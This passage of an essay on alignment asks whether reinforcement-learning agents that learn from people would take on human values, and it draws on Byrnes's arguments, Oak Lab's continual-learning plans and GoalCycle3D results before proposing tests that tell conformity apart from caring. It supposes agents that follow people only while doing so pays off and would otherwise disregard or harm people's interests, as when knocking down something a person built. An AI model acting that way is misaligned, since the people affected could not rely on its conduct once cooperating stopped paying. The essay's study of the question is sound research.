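Ravi Mhatre, one of the company's investors, suggested to WIRED that the approach might produce better-aligned AI because it depends less on learning from human behaviour. Byrnes takes nearly the opposite view, that today's language models are mostly pleasant because they inherit their tendencies from human text. Mhatre has a point, since human text also contains a great deal of cheating and cruelty. But an agent that doesn't learn from the bad examples or the good ones has no human tendencies, and they have to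 come from something else.

Sutton also started a company, Oak Lab, in 2026. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he left Keen, John Carmack's AI company, to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts of power. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Oak Lab wants agents to learn continually from their own experience "rather than from us". Its founders hold that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent must keep updating what it knows.

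If they are right, S may never fall to zero, because another actor will always have seen something the agent has not. This gives an agent a reason to keep learning from others, though not necessarily from people. With continual learning, the reward would also put constant pressure on any habit of listening to people.

### Would human values come with the ability to learn socially?

Children pick up much of what they care about from the people around them. An agent good at learning from people might do the same, and so acquire human values without anyone writing them into its reward. After gaining from following people in thousands of situations, it might come to follow them out of habit, even where it gained nothing.

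There is some evidence that an agent could keep following people when it no longer benefits. The GoalCycle3D agent followed the anti-expert even though this reduced its reward, so training had given it a tendency to follow others that wasn't limited to cases where following helped. A learned tendency can also last because it keeps the agent from experiences that would change it. Byrnes points out that many people refuse to try an addictive drug because they do not want to become addicts, so they never have the rewarding experience that would teach them to want it. Similarly, an agent that had come to value doing as people do might never try acting differently.

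Byrnes nevertheless rejects the hope, using the example of Ahmed, a man standing in a queue. An observer learns that Ahmed wants ice cream, that people in the queue get some after a few minutes, and that nobody minds. These facts about the world give the observer a reason to join the queue only if the observer already wants ice cream. Understanding other minds does not change this, since hunters also use what they know about animals' minds to hunt them.

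Most people feel some pull to do as others do, which Byrnes attributes to innate social drives that act as part of the human reward. People imitate because they want to, and are more likely to take up skateboarding if someone they admire does it than if someone they despise does. An agent without such drives would treat people as a source of useful information. Byrnes also disputes the assumption that an agent that gains by cooperating in 95% of situations will cooperate in the other 5%.

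*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that maximising reward can by itself produce social intelligence and imitation. Even if this is correct, it explains why an agent would become able to imitate, which is compatible with Byrnes's argument. If imitation arises because it earns reward, people have no assurance about what the agent will do when imitation stops earning it.

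Most results so far fit the view that agents treat people as a source of information. The GoalCycle3D agent grew more independent, and in the fruit task a learner watched its teacher in order to take the other fruit. Following the anti-expert is only weak evidence for the other view, because the agent's weights were frozen.

### An experiment that could tell the two apart

Researchers could test whether an agent uses people only as a source of information or has come to value doing as they do. They could train it with demonstrators until it could also find its way alone, and then add a patch of ground that every demonstrator walks around, even though crossing it is harmless and saves five steps. At first, the agent should avoid the patch in either case, because the detour might be a sign of danger. The researchers would therefore start it on the patch a few times so that it learned there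 was no penalty. After that, it should take the shortcut if it uses people only for information, and keep walking around if it values doing as they do. If it keeps walking around, the researchers could lengthen the detour to see how much reward it would give up.

Training would have to continue during the test, because the agent might otherwise walk around out of a habit that a little more experience would remove. The researchers could also replace the demonstrators with moving arrows that took the same routes, much as the starling experimenters replaced a bird with a fishing line. If the agent conformed to the arrows just as readily, it would have shown no special regard for people.

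An agent can conform to what people do without caring what happens to them. A test for caring could run the short cut through something a person had built, with no penalty for knocking it down and nobody to demonstrate the way around. An agent that had picked up human values should go around anyway, while one that had only learned to use people as guides would have no reason to.
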